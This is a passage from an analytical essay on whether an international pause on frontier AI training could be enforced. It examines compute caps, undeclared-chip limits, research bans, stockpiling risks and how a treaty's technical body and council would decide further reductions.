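Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because very few individuals own that many, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, aren't sure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They say the limit might have to fall to 8 chips, but if progress continues at 3x a year, halving the limit would offset less than eight months of it. A limit of one chip would affect anyone with about $30,000 of equipment.

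The threshold above which a training run needs approval would also have to fall, from 10²² to 10²⁰ FLOP after 4.2 years, so smaller users would need approval too. A single H100 can perform 10²⁰ FLOP in about 28 hours, and American and Chinese inspectors couldn't attend every run of that size.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while millions or even tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. As the cost of training a dangerous system fell, the number of people able to train one would rise from thousands towards millions. If 10,000 groups could train one and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, the chance that nobody tried that year would be 37 per cent.

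A state might use such a system to disarm a great power. A small group probably couldn't, but it could publish the weights, and limits on training would then no longer contain the danger. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) suggest in *Is a pause enforceable?* that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can't enforce the rules. Peter Barnett describes ways to postpone the breakdown, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that training across several sites would create. Competent evaders might be able to disguise that traffic.

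Tightening also makes the pause less valuable to the governments that keep it. In the earlier two-state example, the pause was worth 5 and a breakout 3.4 on the day of signing. If tightening kept the response window at its original length, a breakout would still be worth 3.4, so the pause could lose up to 1.6 in value before a government preferred to defect. If its value fell by 0.4 each year, that margin would be gone in four years.

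Domestic politics could end the tightening sooner. Limits that at first affected only a few companies would come to affect universities, small businesses and hobbyists, creating many more opponents, most of whom would never have built anything dangerous. The US government would also have to pay for any chips it took from people. Governments and companies that expected tighter limits might buy chips in advance. Peter Barnett warns that states might stockpile before a ban, and a published timetable of reductions would give them a reason to do so throughout the pause.

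### What an indefinite pause would require

In 2023 Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett) argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a global police state. He put the chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at 10 to 50 per cent. He thought, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which then cost around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues later set their cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. If Matthew Barnett is right, a cap fixed at that level would eventually permit human-level AI.

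He also doubted that making chips expensive would help for long. If an international ban made them 11 times as expensive, the effect would disappear in seven to ten years if the price of computation kept halving about every two to three years, as it has since 1945. If better algorithms also halved the required computation every nine months, in line with one estimate for image recognition, the effect would disappear in about two years.

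Any country that broke the pause could become immensely rich. Matthew Barnett compared this with tax havens, which survive despite other governments' repeated attempts to close them. Resisting such a temptation for more than a few decades would probably require a world government able to watch researchers and small computers everywhere. He also thought that overhang could turn a temporary pause into an indefinite one, because governments would fear the jump in capability that would follow if they lifted it. He accepted that a police state might be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he didn't think the evidence showed that a catastrophe was imminent.

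Scher and colleagues agree with much of the technical argument. They write that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept growing, that governments might not be able to monitor them, and that such monitoring would be morally undesirable. They propose restricting research before that happens. They also argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might put one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show how intrusive a pause would be in its thirtieth year.

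Governments could also extend the hardwired pause to consumers by requiring phones and laptops that can't train AI. This would be less intrusive than watching what people do, but older machines would remain in use, and some buyers already avoid hardware that restricts what they can run. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more optimistic about what governments might attempt, arguing that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world and that efforts on the necessary scale have many precedents.

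Matthew Barnett's objection is strong against a permanent pause, because nobody has shown how to stop efficiency gains for good, but weaker against a ten-year pause with an effective ban on research. Without such a ban, the problem he describes could begin within three years, when the limit on undeclared chips would have to fall to a single H100.

### Whether bans on research or chips are enough

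If a research ban cut the yearly gain in training efficiency from 3x to 1.2x, a cap would take 25 years to fall by a factor of 100, instead of 4.2 years. The limit on undeclared chips would take 15 years to fall from 16 to one. Governments would still need to tighten both, but they would have years to negotiate each step.

Halting chip production alone would achieve less. If a fifth of the chips wore out each year while methods improved 3x, effective compute available for training would still grow 2.4x a year. If a research ban also held improvement in methods to 1.2x, effective compute would fall by 4 per cent a year, and the limits could stay where they were. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly notes that governments may need to restrict algorithmic progress as well as access to chips.

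The chip ban would be easier to enforce. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes stopping production as simple, with fairly minimal monitoring of a few key suppliers. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* proposes also removing existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they prefer to keep the chips under inspection so people can continue using today's AI.

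Research is harder to control because it is much less visible. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. In a talk on the draft treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell benign activities from dangerous ones. Peter Barnett adds that tracking human researchers would be far less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so if governments lowered a limit because of a new method, they might have to keep it low for the rest of the pause.

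Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If someone published a method with the same effect during a pause, the cap would have to fall at once from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the limit on undeclared chips from 16 to 2.

### Who would decide each reduction

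The September proposal leaves reductions to an unspecified authority overseeing the pause. Under the draft treaty, a technical body would propose changes to an executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the training limits or the number of chips allowed outside inspection. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto it.

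If efficiency triples each year, it rises by only about 9 per cent in 30 days, so ordinary progress would seldom require the emergency power, which would mainly be used after a jump in efficiency. But the draft allows 120 days to find every group of more than 16 chips, and finding every group of more than 2 would be much harder, so the emergency change could expire before inspectors had finished looking.

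Because either country could veto a change, the existing limit would tend to stay in force. A government preparing a breakout could block a reduction, but so could an honest government worried about the economic cost, so a veto would not be clear evidence of a planned breakout. Challenge inspections of suspicious sites would also need both countries' consent, although each would keep using its own intelligence services. The technical body would also find it harder to argue for a reduction because detailed evidence of a better training method could teach others how to use it.

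A treaty could instead lower the limits automatically unless both countries agreed to stop the reductions. Negotiators would then have to guess in advance how fast training methods would improve. If thetreaty lowered the cap 3x a year, it would be 100 times lower after 4.2 years. If a research ban had held progress to 1.2x a year, the cap would then be about 47 times lower than necessary. If methods had improved 6x a year, it would be 18 times too high. Governments could also work out from a fixed schedule when the limits would reach ordinary computers, and those that expected the pause to fail at that point would have a reason to leave earlier.

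Testing the models that inspectors had approved could replace some of this guesswork. The technical body would lower the limits when systems trained with the same amount of computation became more capable. This would work well for methods that leaked to everyone, but a state that had secretly found a better method would keep it out of any run that inspectors could test.
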